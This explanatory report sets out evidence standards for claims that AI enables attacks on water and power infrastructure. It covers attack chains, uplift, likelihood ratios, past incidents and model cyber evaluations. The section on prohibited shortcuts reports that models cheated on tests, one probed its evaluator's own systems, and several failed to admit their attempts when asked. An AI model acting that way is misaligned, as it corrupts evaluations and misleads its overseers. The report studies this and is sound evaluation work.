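# Evidence standards for claims that AI enables attacks on critical infrastructure

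## What it means to say that AI enables an attack on infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would harm public safety or the economy, such as water, power, transport and health care. Computers run most of these systems, and people broke into those computers long before AI could help them. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text and code, can now find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them and work through long tasks with little supervision. AI laboratories, governments and security firms therefore increasingly warn that AI enables attacks on infrastructure. These warnings affect which models companies release, what governments regulate and how small water utilities spend their security budgets. The evidence behind them is very uneven. Some comes from laboratory puzzles, some from the logs of real break-ins, and some is only an official's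 statement that AI played a part.

### Four claims in one sentence

Take the sentence "AI was used to attack a water utility". It can carry four different claims, each of which needs its own proof.

The weakest claim is presence, which means that someone involved in the attack used an AI model at some point. An account record or a chat log can establish this. Contribution is a stronger claim. It means that the model's output helped carry out the attack, for instance because the attackers ran a script it wrote. Necessity is stronger still, and means that the attack would have failed without AI. Logs can't show this directly, because they only record what happened with AI. Physical effect means that a pump stopped, a breaker opened or water pressure fell. It is independent of the other three claims, and can be true of an attack in which nobody used AI.

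If AI was necessary to an attack, it contributed to it, and if it contributed, it was present. But AI can be present without contributing, and it can contribute without being necessary. None of the three implies a physical effect. In August, the US National Security Agency and its partners warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers (NSA, 2026). They described reconnaissance and tool development, so they were claiming that AI contributed to the early part of an attack. A headline about AI "hitting" the water supply would go well beyond that claim.

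### Office computers and control systems

The phrase "critical infrastructure" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the organisation attacked rather than the equipment affected. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). In this sense, a thief who copies files from a police department's server has attacked critical infrastructure, even if the theft affects no physical equipment.

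The more important distinction is between information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT is an organisation's office computers, servers and business networks, where the usual harm is theft, fraud or lost work. OT is the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment. Many OT systems use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that directly operate equipment such as pumps and valves. A PLC in a water tower might read the tank's level, compare it with a set value and switch a pump on or off. Operators watch many such devices from a control room, on screens that show readings and accept commands.

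The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, attributes many of the differences between OT and ordinary IT to the fact that programs in OT devices act directly on the physical world. OT security puts safety first, then correct and continuous operation, then secrecy. OT systems were once isolated and ran on specialised hardware and software. Operators have since connected many of them to business networks and the internet, which makes remote work easier but gives outsiders more ways in. In a well-designed plant, staff can fall back from full automation to running the equipment by hand, a defence that office networks lack.

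### From the office network to the pump

An attack chain is the sequence of stages from first entry to the attacker's final goal. The standard account for industrial systems, *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), divides attacks into an intrusion stage and a control-system stage.

The intrusion stage resembles espionage. Attackers study the target, choose a way in, enter the network, and set up a way to control what they have planted there. They then explore the network, collecting passwords and engineering documents and finding routes to the control system. Much of what they need may be on ordinary office computers or held by a supplier. In the control-system stage, which may come months later, they use that knowledge to build an attack designed for that particular plant, test it on similar equipment, and then deliver it.

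An attacker who has fully breached the office network still has most of the difficult work to do. Office networks are similar, so attackers can reuse their tools and methods from one victim to the next. But a plant's control system depends on the plant's engineering, and Assante and Lee argued that attackers need extensive knowledge of it to cause a chosen effect. Disabling a control system is far easier than making the process it controls behave in a chosen way or keeping the ability to attack again.

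Assante and Lee described two campaigns that differed in how far they went. The people behind Havex, a spying malware, gathered data on industrial systems from thousands of sites over at least three years, but when Assante and Lee wrote, nobody had documented an attempt by the Havex operators to disrupt a plant. Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment site, went through both stages, and its makers may have spent years collecting information first.

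A little arithmetic shows how much can go missing between stages. The probability of a physical effect is a product:

P(effect) = P(entry) × P(control system, given entry) × P(disruption, given control system)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance of a physical effect is 0.01, or one attempt in a hundred. Suppose AI raises the chance of entry from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. A test of entry alone would show a 90% success rate, but the chance of a physical effect would rise only to 0.018. Even that may be too high, since the additional attackers who get in are likely to be less skilled and less able to go further.

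Failure at an early stage of the chain does not prove that a plant is safe. An attacker can skip the intrusion stage if the operator has left controllers reachable from the internet. Assante and Lee also noted that searching a control network for devices can interrupt its communications or make components fail, so a spy may cause a disruption without intending one.

### Uplift

Uplift is the difference between what a person or group achieves with AI and what the same people would achieve without it. Without AI, they would still have search engines, manuals, ordinary hacking tools and colleagues. If a model explains something that the first page of search results explains equally well, the model has contributed, but the uplift is close to zero.

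Uplift therefore depends on both the model and the user, so testing the model alone cannot measure it. If AI raises novices' success rate on a task from 2% to 6% and experts' from 80% to 84%, both groups gain four percentage points, but the novices' rate triples while the experts' increases by one twentieth. Someone concerned about many unskilled attackers will look at the novices, and someone concerned about hostile states will look at the experts, perhaps at their speed more than their success rate.

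In the extreme case of uplift, AI is necessary, meaning that the attack would have failed without it. Lesser uplift can still do harm. Attackers who could have broken into any one of a hundred utilities by hand may not have had time to break into all of them. AI would then be necessary for the campaign but not for any single intrusion, so anyone who claims that AI was necessary has to specify which they mean.

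A claim that evidence could confirm or refute has to name five things:

- the actor's skill, including whether the person knows industrial systems or only office networks;
- the target and its defences, above all whether there was an active defender, meaning a person or tool that notices an attack under way and responds to it;
- the AI model and the date, because results for one model go stale within months;
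- the outcome, placed at a definite stage of the attack chain;
- the comparison, which is what the same actor could do without AI.

The claim "AI helps hackers attack water systems" doesn't specify the attackers, the model, the target, what the attackers achieved, or how they would have done without AI. A testable version, with invented figures, might be that in November 2026, security professionals with no industrial experience, using a named model, got from the office network to the control system of a simulated and monitored utility in 6 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 for similar people without AI. This version covers only access to the control system, not any physical effect.

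### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

Evidence for such claims is seldom conclusive, and the likelihood ratio is a way to grade it. The ratio expresses how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and evidence E,

likelihood ratio = P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)

The ratio tells a reader how to revise an opinion stated as odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is:

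posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a hypothesis H are its odds before seeing the evidence E, and the posterior odds are its odds after. By Bayes' theorem, P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E). Dividing this by the same formula for not-H cancels P(E) and shows that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H).

Suppose a reader gives a 20 per cent probability to the claim that AI contributed to an attack, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Investigators then find a script with the explanatory comments typical of AI-written code. Suppose such scripts turn up in 60 per cent of attacks to which AI contributed and in 30 per cent of the rest, since some people write such comments themselves and others copy code. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 0.5 and the probability to one in three. Now suppose the investigators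 instead recovered the attackers' conversations with a model. If this might happen in half of the attacks to which AI contributed and in perhaps 1 per cent of the rest, the likelihood ratio would be 50, which would raise the odds to 12.5 and the probability to about 93 per cent. These numbers are invented, and people will dispute them in real cases, but stating them shows which estimates people disagree about.

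The same evidence can be strong for one claim and worthless for another. The recovered conversations do little to distinguish the claim that the attackers needed AI from the claim that they used it but could have managed without it. The attackers would have left the conversations behind in either case, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the odds barely change. A reader may multiply likelihood ratios only where each item of evidence adds something new, and ten news stories about a single government warning count as one item.

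### Attacks without AI

Any estimate of necessity or uplift needs a baseline, and the 2015 attacks on Ukrainian power companies provide one. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, describes these as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages. The attackers entered the office networks through infected email attachments, stole passwords and moved into the control systems, where they may have spent six months or more. They then opened the breakers using the companies' own control software. A later case study, *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, an OT security programme, reports that the attacks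 affected more than 50 substations.

Press accounts blamed malware for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. E-ISAC and SANS concluded that the malware lacked the components to cause a blackout, and that it had served to gain access and delay repairs. They judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their patient reconnaissance and ability to carry out a synchronised operation at several sites. Proof that an AI model can write malware would therefore address a part of the operation that, by their analysis, did not itself cause the blackout.

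In December 2016, attackers struck Ukraine's power system again and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) analyzes the malware they reportedly used. Neither this attack nor the one in 2015 relied on a language model, since ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. Skilled and patient groups could therefore complete the whole attack chain without one.

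The attacks of 2026 need more careful assessment than earlier ones, because by then anybody could use a capable AI model. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the FBI and six other US agencies issued in April and updated in July, describes a campaign against internet-exposed controllers in the water, energy and government sectors. The campaign had disrupted controllers since at least March and in a few cases caused operational disruption and financial loss. At one site the attackers loaded an altered program that overrode instructions for keeping the equipment within safe limits. The agencies' technical account of these attacks does not mention AI.

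A second wave followed in late July. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued by the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, records incidents at utilities in at least seven states, with effects including lost pressure and flooding. On the same day, CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Neither alert names an attacker or mentions AI. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The security firm LevelBlue (2026) treated the July wave and the earlier Iranian campaign as closely related but separate.

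The Minnesota attacks also show how much the meaning of "physical effect" can vary. Attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems there on 26 and 27 July. In the town of Braham, the water plant went offline and the city asked residents to use less water until treatment resumed (The Hacker News, 2026). ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that staff restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, and that no household lost its supply because the tower usually holds enough for two days. Whether this attack had a physical effect depends on whether the term covers a disruption at the plant that never reaches households. Counts of attacks need similar care, because they may include systems that were targeted but not disrupted. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA later put the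 number of internet-exposed water systems targeted in July at more than 100, in at least 12 states. The number of plants that suffered a disruption may be much smaller.

In these cases the attackers could skip the office network because the controllers were already on the internet. LevelBlue observed that ordinary engineering tools, public technical knowledge and insecure settings can be enough to disrupt a process. Attacks on targets like these probably have a high success rate without AI, so AI can do little to raise it, though it could still help attackers find more targets or work faster. Evidence that attackers used AI against an exposed controller would therefore do little to show that AI was necessary.

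We can be less sure that AI played no part in the 2026 attacks than in the Ukraine attacks. Investigators at a utility can examine the controller and the traffic that reached it, but they rarely see what the attacker did on their own computer. If official alerts would omit AI in, say, 80 per cent of the cases where it had contributed and in all the cases where it had not, then an alert that doesn't mention AI has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers the odds that AI contributed by only a fifth. Another reason for doubt is that a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, CyberAv3ngers, has reportedly used AI. According to Fixed Intel, OpenAI said in October 2024 that the group had used ChatGPT for reconnaissance and for help with exploiting flaws and avoiding detection. The US agencies blame CyberAv3ngers for a similar campaign that began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices.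 The official alerts document no role for AI in the 2026 attacks, but they don't establish that it had none.

### Why nobody runs the direct experiment

The most direct test would send matched teams of attackers, some with AI and some without, against a large sample of working plants and compare how often each group caused a failure. This would be irresponsible, because even probing can upset live equipment, and the people who could lose clean water or power have not agreed to take part. A plant whose staff have fought off one team is also a different target for the next. Researchers and officials therefore use indirect evidence. They test models on single hacking tasks, run whole attack chains on simulated networks, and hold trials in which some people have AI and others do not. They also examine the traces of real intrusions and collect warnings and statistics from governments and security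 firms. Simulations and trials allow controlled comparisons but are less realistic. Real intrusions involve live targets and defenders, but there is almost never a record of what the same attackers would have done without AI.

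## Red-teaming and single-task tests of models

The cheapest way to gather evidence about AI and hacking is to give a model one task at a time on a computer where it can't do harm. AI laboratories run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Government institutes and academics run similar tests. But a single task covers only a small part of an attack on a water or power plant, and nearly all the tasks in use concern IT.

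### Experts, exam questions and hidden flags

Red-teaming is authorised testing in which experts act as attackers to find out what they can get a system or model to do. For AI models, the term covers two kinds of test. Some red-teamers try to get past a model's safeguards to see whether it will help with a harmful request. Others switch the safeguards off and measure what the model can do. A high score with safeguards off therefore doesn't show what the public would get from the released product.

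OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an ability test of this sort. OpenAI's experts told the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and the core of a widely used operating system, both hardened with several layers of protection. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not contribute ideas, so that the outcome would reflect the model's skill and not theirs. Working with up to 64 helper agents, the model broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, so they had the model adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The model compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

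Expert red-teaming can find abilities that no standard test covers, but its results are hard to generalise because they come from a handful of targets and depend on how the experts set up the work. OpenAI withheld the product names and methods because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. That was right, but it means outsiders can't repeat the test. The exercise also had no comparison group of experts working without the model, so it measured ability rather than uplift.

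Knowledge questions are much easier to repeat. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from professional certification exams and took 80%, a typical pass mark, as the level of a human expert. Leading models scored close to perfect on general IT security, and many also passed on the basic concepts of OT security. Only one model passed on the main formal standard for OT security, with 81%, and the best score on configuring one vendor's security products was 62.4%. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. The questions came from public websites where candidates share exam material, so some may have been in the models' training data. The larger limitation is that a model can know what a protocol is for without being able to use it.

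Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges test whether a model can act. Each is a self-contained hacking exercise, solved by finding a hidden piece of text called the flag. The designer builds a weakness into a simulated computer and puts the flag behind it, so that only someone who has exploited the weakness should be able to read it. Scoring needs no judgement because the flag is either right or wrong. Designers can also grade the difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three sets that Google has used, at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, along with eight challenges on reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, grades its tasks by the experience a person would need. The 70 tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading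 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* range from the easiest 18, for people with a technical background but little security experience, to the hardest 8, for experts with more than ten years of security experience.

Unlike a real attacker at the start of an attack, a capture-the-flag (CTF) player knows that a weakness exists, roughly where it is, and how to tell when the job is done. CTF challenges also usually have no active defender, so a clumsy attempt has no consequences, whereas in a plant it might alert the staff or stop the equipment.

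CTF scores also depend on how many attempts the tester allows. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task one time in five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of solving it at least once in five attempts, so a tester could truthfully report either 20% or 67%. The higher figure better fits an attacker who can retry freely, for instance on a stolen copy of the software. The lower figure better fits an attacker on a monitored network, where the first failure may set off an alarm.

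### Results in the system cards

By 2026 many of the older tests were too easy for the leading models. OpenAI retired its own CTF suite because GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors scored too close to the maximum to tell models apart. Anthropic reported that when it released Claude Mythos Preview, no public test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) was hard enough to measure the model. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared soon afterwards. In both, the model has to turn known flaws in real software into working exploits.

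The table compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores come from OpenAI and from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, so the table leaves out a newer model.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component | 100% | 78.5% |
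| ExploitBench, newer flaws | The same, with flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in several kinds of software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in large browser components | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in 22 pieces of software, nearly all of them previously unknown | 45.5% | 4.5% |

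The first two rows give the model's scores as 100% on older flaws and 39% on flaws that became public after its training data ended. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the 100%, meaning that the model had met some of the older flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that one. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the 100% pools five attempts per flaw and allows partial credit, while the 39% is a rate of complete success. Even so, 39% is the better guide to what the model can do with a flaw it has never seen.

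The security company Irregular tested the same model for OpenAI. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had planted flaws in these targets, so a way in was not guaranteed. The model solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the seven in the top class. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that such difficulty labels are rough. On narrower tasks, the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at exploiting flaws. Its success rate at evasion, which matters for plants with an active defender, was the one that hardly changed, at 52% compared with 51% for its predecessor.

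In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had improved at finding flaws but was still well behind Mythos 5, the company's specialised-access model, at exploiting them. In a later card, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest cyber models up to that point. Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% on ExploitGym and Opus 5 scored 22.0%, according to noze. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialised model reached that score in November. Small differences between companies' scores mean little because scores depend on the computing budget and tools that each tester allows.

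Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes working with specialists to estimate the cost of each step of a high-impact attack, then judging how far AI could reduce it. This comes closer to measuring uplift than a success rate does, although it relies on the specialists' estimates. Google sets an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers critical. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to an earlier generation than the OpenAI models above, passed the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

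The single-task tests that these companies name target browsers, operating systems, databases, phones and similar products, and none of them tests OT. OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems among the three catastrophes that its cyber safeguards are meant to prevent, but it infers the risk from the model's ability with ordinary software. That inference is reasonable for the intrusion stage of an attack but much weaker for the control-system stage. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top cyber level on its scale, which means roughly that the model can attack well-protected systems without human help. That rating is little evidence of whether the model could make a pump or a breaker behave in a chosen way. Nobody reported testing this, so the results don't rule it out either.

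### CritBench

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), an academic paper published in April, tested five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, the installations where modern power grids switch and transform electricity. In 30 of the tasks, the model reads configuration files that describe a substation's equipment. In another 30, it analyses recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21, it connects to an emulated device over a network and has to learn something from it or change its state. Each model attempted the tasks in three separate runs.

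The scoring of the live tasks is a strength. A program that the model can't access checks whether the emulated device changed state, so the model can't pass just by claiming success.

The researchers ran the models under two conditions. In the baseline, the models worked almost entirely through a general command line. In the other, they also had specialised tools for the industrial protocols, so they could call a ready-made function instead of composing each message from scratch. Across comparable runs, the tools raised the success rate from 58.1% to 77.8%. The table shows the results by task group for GPT-5.1, the best model, and for a simple average of all five.

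| Task group | GPT-5.1, no special tools | GPT-5.1, with tools | Five-model average, no special tools | Five-model average, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files (30) | 95.7% | 94.7% | 77.5% | 92.8% |
| Recorded traffic (30) | 85.0% | 93.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Live systems (21) | 60.1% | 98.1% | 41.0% | 79.4% |

(These averages imply an overall rise from about 65% to 83%, somewhat above the published 58.1% and 77.8%, so the published figures presumably pool the runs in a different way.)

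The special tools largely removed the models' difficulty with live systems. Without them, the models read files well and handled recorded traffic fairly well, but their average success rate on live systems was only 41%. Keppler and colleagues observed that the models knew the terminology of the substation standard but struggled to keep track of a device's state over a sequence of steps. With the tools, the average on live systems rose to 79%, slightly above the average for recorded traffic. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 went from 25.5% to 82.4%. Since the model was the same in both conditions, most of the apparent inability was due to a lack of suitable tools.

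A skilled group could build tools of this kind once and reuse them, so the higher figure is more relevant to them. A novice might only reach the lower one, unless a newer model could write the tools for them, which CritBench did not test.

Even a 98% score on CritBench's live tasks does not show that a model could cause a blackout. The substation devices were software emulations that did not run the manufacturers' own software, and no electricity flowed. The model started with a network connection to the device, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. No defender was active, and no operator could switch to manual control. CritBench is good evidence that models from around the end of 2025 could read substation data and operate emulated equipment when they had suitable tools, but it provides no evidence about the rest of the attack chain.

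### Elicitation and token budgets

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through tools, instructions and computing budget. CritBench varied the tools. The computing budget matters as much, and testers usually express it as a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may read and write during one attempt.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the token budget affects the scores of up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, including 71 CTF challenges. It allowed between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. When a model's working memory filled up, the model replaced its earlier work with a summary and continued. Models could also submit answers repeatedly. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity.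 Newer models scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore increasingly understate what new models can do, and a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

In the cyber tests, the testers told the models whether they had completed the task, which may have helped the models by signaling when to try again. An attacker trying to log in to a server gets the same feedback automatically, but one trying to disturb a physical process from a distance may not be able to see whether it worked.

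McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of success against computing budget instead of a single score. Results at large budgets are relevant to states and other well-funded attackers, and results at small budgets to people with little money. But even the large budgets cost little. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. At that rate, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows in many of its single-task tests would cost about $2, which is less than most attackers targeting a power company would be willing to spend.

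Testers can also train a model further on the skill they are worried about. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI to judge the risks of releasing the company's open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone could then download and retrain. After they trained it to solve CTF challenges, it still did worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level for cybersecurity. Because the researchers had tried hard to make the model succeed, its failure is stronger evidence than a failure in an ordinary test.

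These results lead to an asymmetry in how to read any test of ability. One verified success proves that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions and at least sometimes. A failure shows that the model can't do it only if the elicitation was strong. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. A model that lacks the ability always fails, so for the claim that the model lacks it,

likelihood ratio of a failure = 1 ÷ P(failure, given that the model has the ability)

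Suppose a weak test, with few tokens and no special tools, brings out an existing ability only 40% of the time. A model with the ability fails 60% of the time and a model without it always fails, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, in favor of the ability being absent. A reader who started at even odds would move to a 63% probability that the model lacks the ability. If a strong test brings the ability out 95% of the time, the ratio is 20 and the probability rises to 95%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones exactly. But a developer who cites a model's failures in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is relying on an estimate of how often the test would bring out the ability, even if the developer doesn't state one.

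The two tests of GPT-6 Astra on hardened software illustrate the problem. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave the model dozens of helper agents and more than a day of running time, and it defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The tests may have differed in the difficulty of their targets as well as in the testers' effort. Still, anyone who concluded from Irregular's result alone that the model couldn't defeat such protections would have been wrong.

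### Time horizons

Success rates on a fixed set of tasks are hard to compare over time, because the tasks become too easy and testers replace them. AISI therefore also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI first determines how long each task would take a human expert, using timed attempts by experts for just over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and uses the success rates to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human time, not how long the model can run or how quickly it finishes.

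AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time in months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that d was 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the revised rate, horizons grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate. The revised estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software work in general, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

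Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then did much better than either trend predicted. How much better is unclear, because AISI's suite has too few hard tasks to measure it. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap.

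To find a model's horizon, testers need tasks long enough that its success rate falls to 80%. If the rate is still near 100% on 12-hour tasks, the horizon is probably longer than 12 hours, but testers can't tell whether it is 15 hours or 15 weeks. The lower limit is also uncertain because it depends on so few tasks. A model that solves only 80% of all tasks of this length would still solve six out of six about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 = 0.26).

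Tightening the token cap would lower the scores again. AISI has a cap partly because success rates without one are too high for it to calculate horizons. But a horizon under a tight cap is mostly useful for comparing models, and it understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do. The remedy is longer and harder tests. AISI has turned to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing whole attack chains. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest range in every completed run.

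The horizons also do not measure skill with OT. AISI describes its single tasks as exercises in areas such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). A doubling time for such tasks may not apply to work on control systems.

### How far open-weight models lag

The strongest models are closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Infrastructure operators can use the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one to prepare.

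AISI estimates this delay by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. On 70 single tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On cyber ranges, the lag for GLM-5.2 was closer to seven months, but AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than single tasks. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed.

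The true lag may be slightly shorter than these figures, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. In a campaign against hundreds of small utilities, that difference could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

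The estimate covers a period before open-weight developers could respond to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether they will match that jump as quickly. If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match those two models between August and November 2026.

### Prohibited shortcuts

A success proves an ability only if the model succeeded in the way the test intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) analyses how often models try something else. It defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that the rules prohibit or that is outside the task's scope. The term does not imply intent to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution and attacking a computer that was not the target.

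All five models that AISI examined tried to cheat, unprompted, in some of their CTF runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. The rates are minimum estimates because AISI used another AI model to search the records for attempts, and that monitor can miss some.

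Shortcuts can inflate a score because the flag looks the same however the model obtained it. A model that finds the answer online is scored as if it had broken into a computer. Suppose a model finds the flag in 60% of its runs and takes a prohibited shortcut in 14% of them. If every shortcut worked and nobody noticed, the score for legitimate solutions could be as low as 46%. The true inflation would normally be smaller, since many shortcuts fail and reviewers catch others.

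Some shortcuts are themselves evidence of hacking ability. In one case, AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. A result like this shows that the model will look for a way in that its testers had not thought of, although it doesn't measure the skill the task was meant to test.

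AISI reads the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, before it publishes a score. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results, though this depends on what its reviewers found. With enough time, reviewers can fairly reliably check recorded actions, such as a visit to a website or a connection to the wrong machine. Models' own accounts are much less useful. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they did not consistently admit them and described them as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning was often no help either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in question in 87% of cases. Transcript review is probably weakest against memorised answers, because a model that recalls a solution from its training data may take no suspicious action.

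Better test design can remove some of the ways a model could pass without the skill being tested. For its ExploitGym results, OpenAI used a version of the test that keeps the model offline, and a second AI model checks that each exploit used the intended flaw. Testers can also write new tasks after a model's training cutoff, as OpenAI did with newer flaws for ExploitBench.

The value of such checks depends on how often a model without the ability would appear to succeed. A model with the ability passes the weak test described earlier 40% of the time. If shortcuts and memorised answers let a model without the ability pass 10% of the time, a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4. If careful verification cuts that 10% rate to 1%, the ratio is 40.

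## Simulated attacks carried through several stages

A model that can solve individual hacking exercises may still fail to carry out an attack, which requires deciding what to try, working in a feasible order, and using the results of each step to begin the next. Testers measure this ability on a simulated network, called a cyber range. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of several kinds of test, the leading models of the time scored about 70% on questions of security knowledge but did much worse in adversarial scenarios with several steps.

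### Linked stages and recovery from errors

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester puts the model directly in front of the weakness, but on a cyber range the model has to find the weakness first. A password taken from one machine may be the only way into the next, in which case the attack stops if the model overlooks the password or loses track of it.

A long chain punishes small errors severely. If an attack has n steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, then

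P(whole chain) = pⁿ

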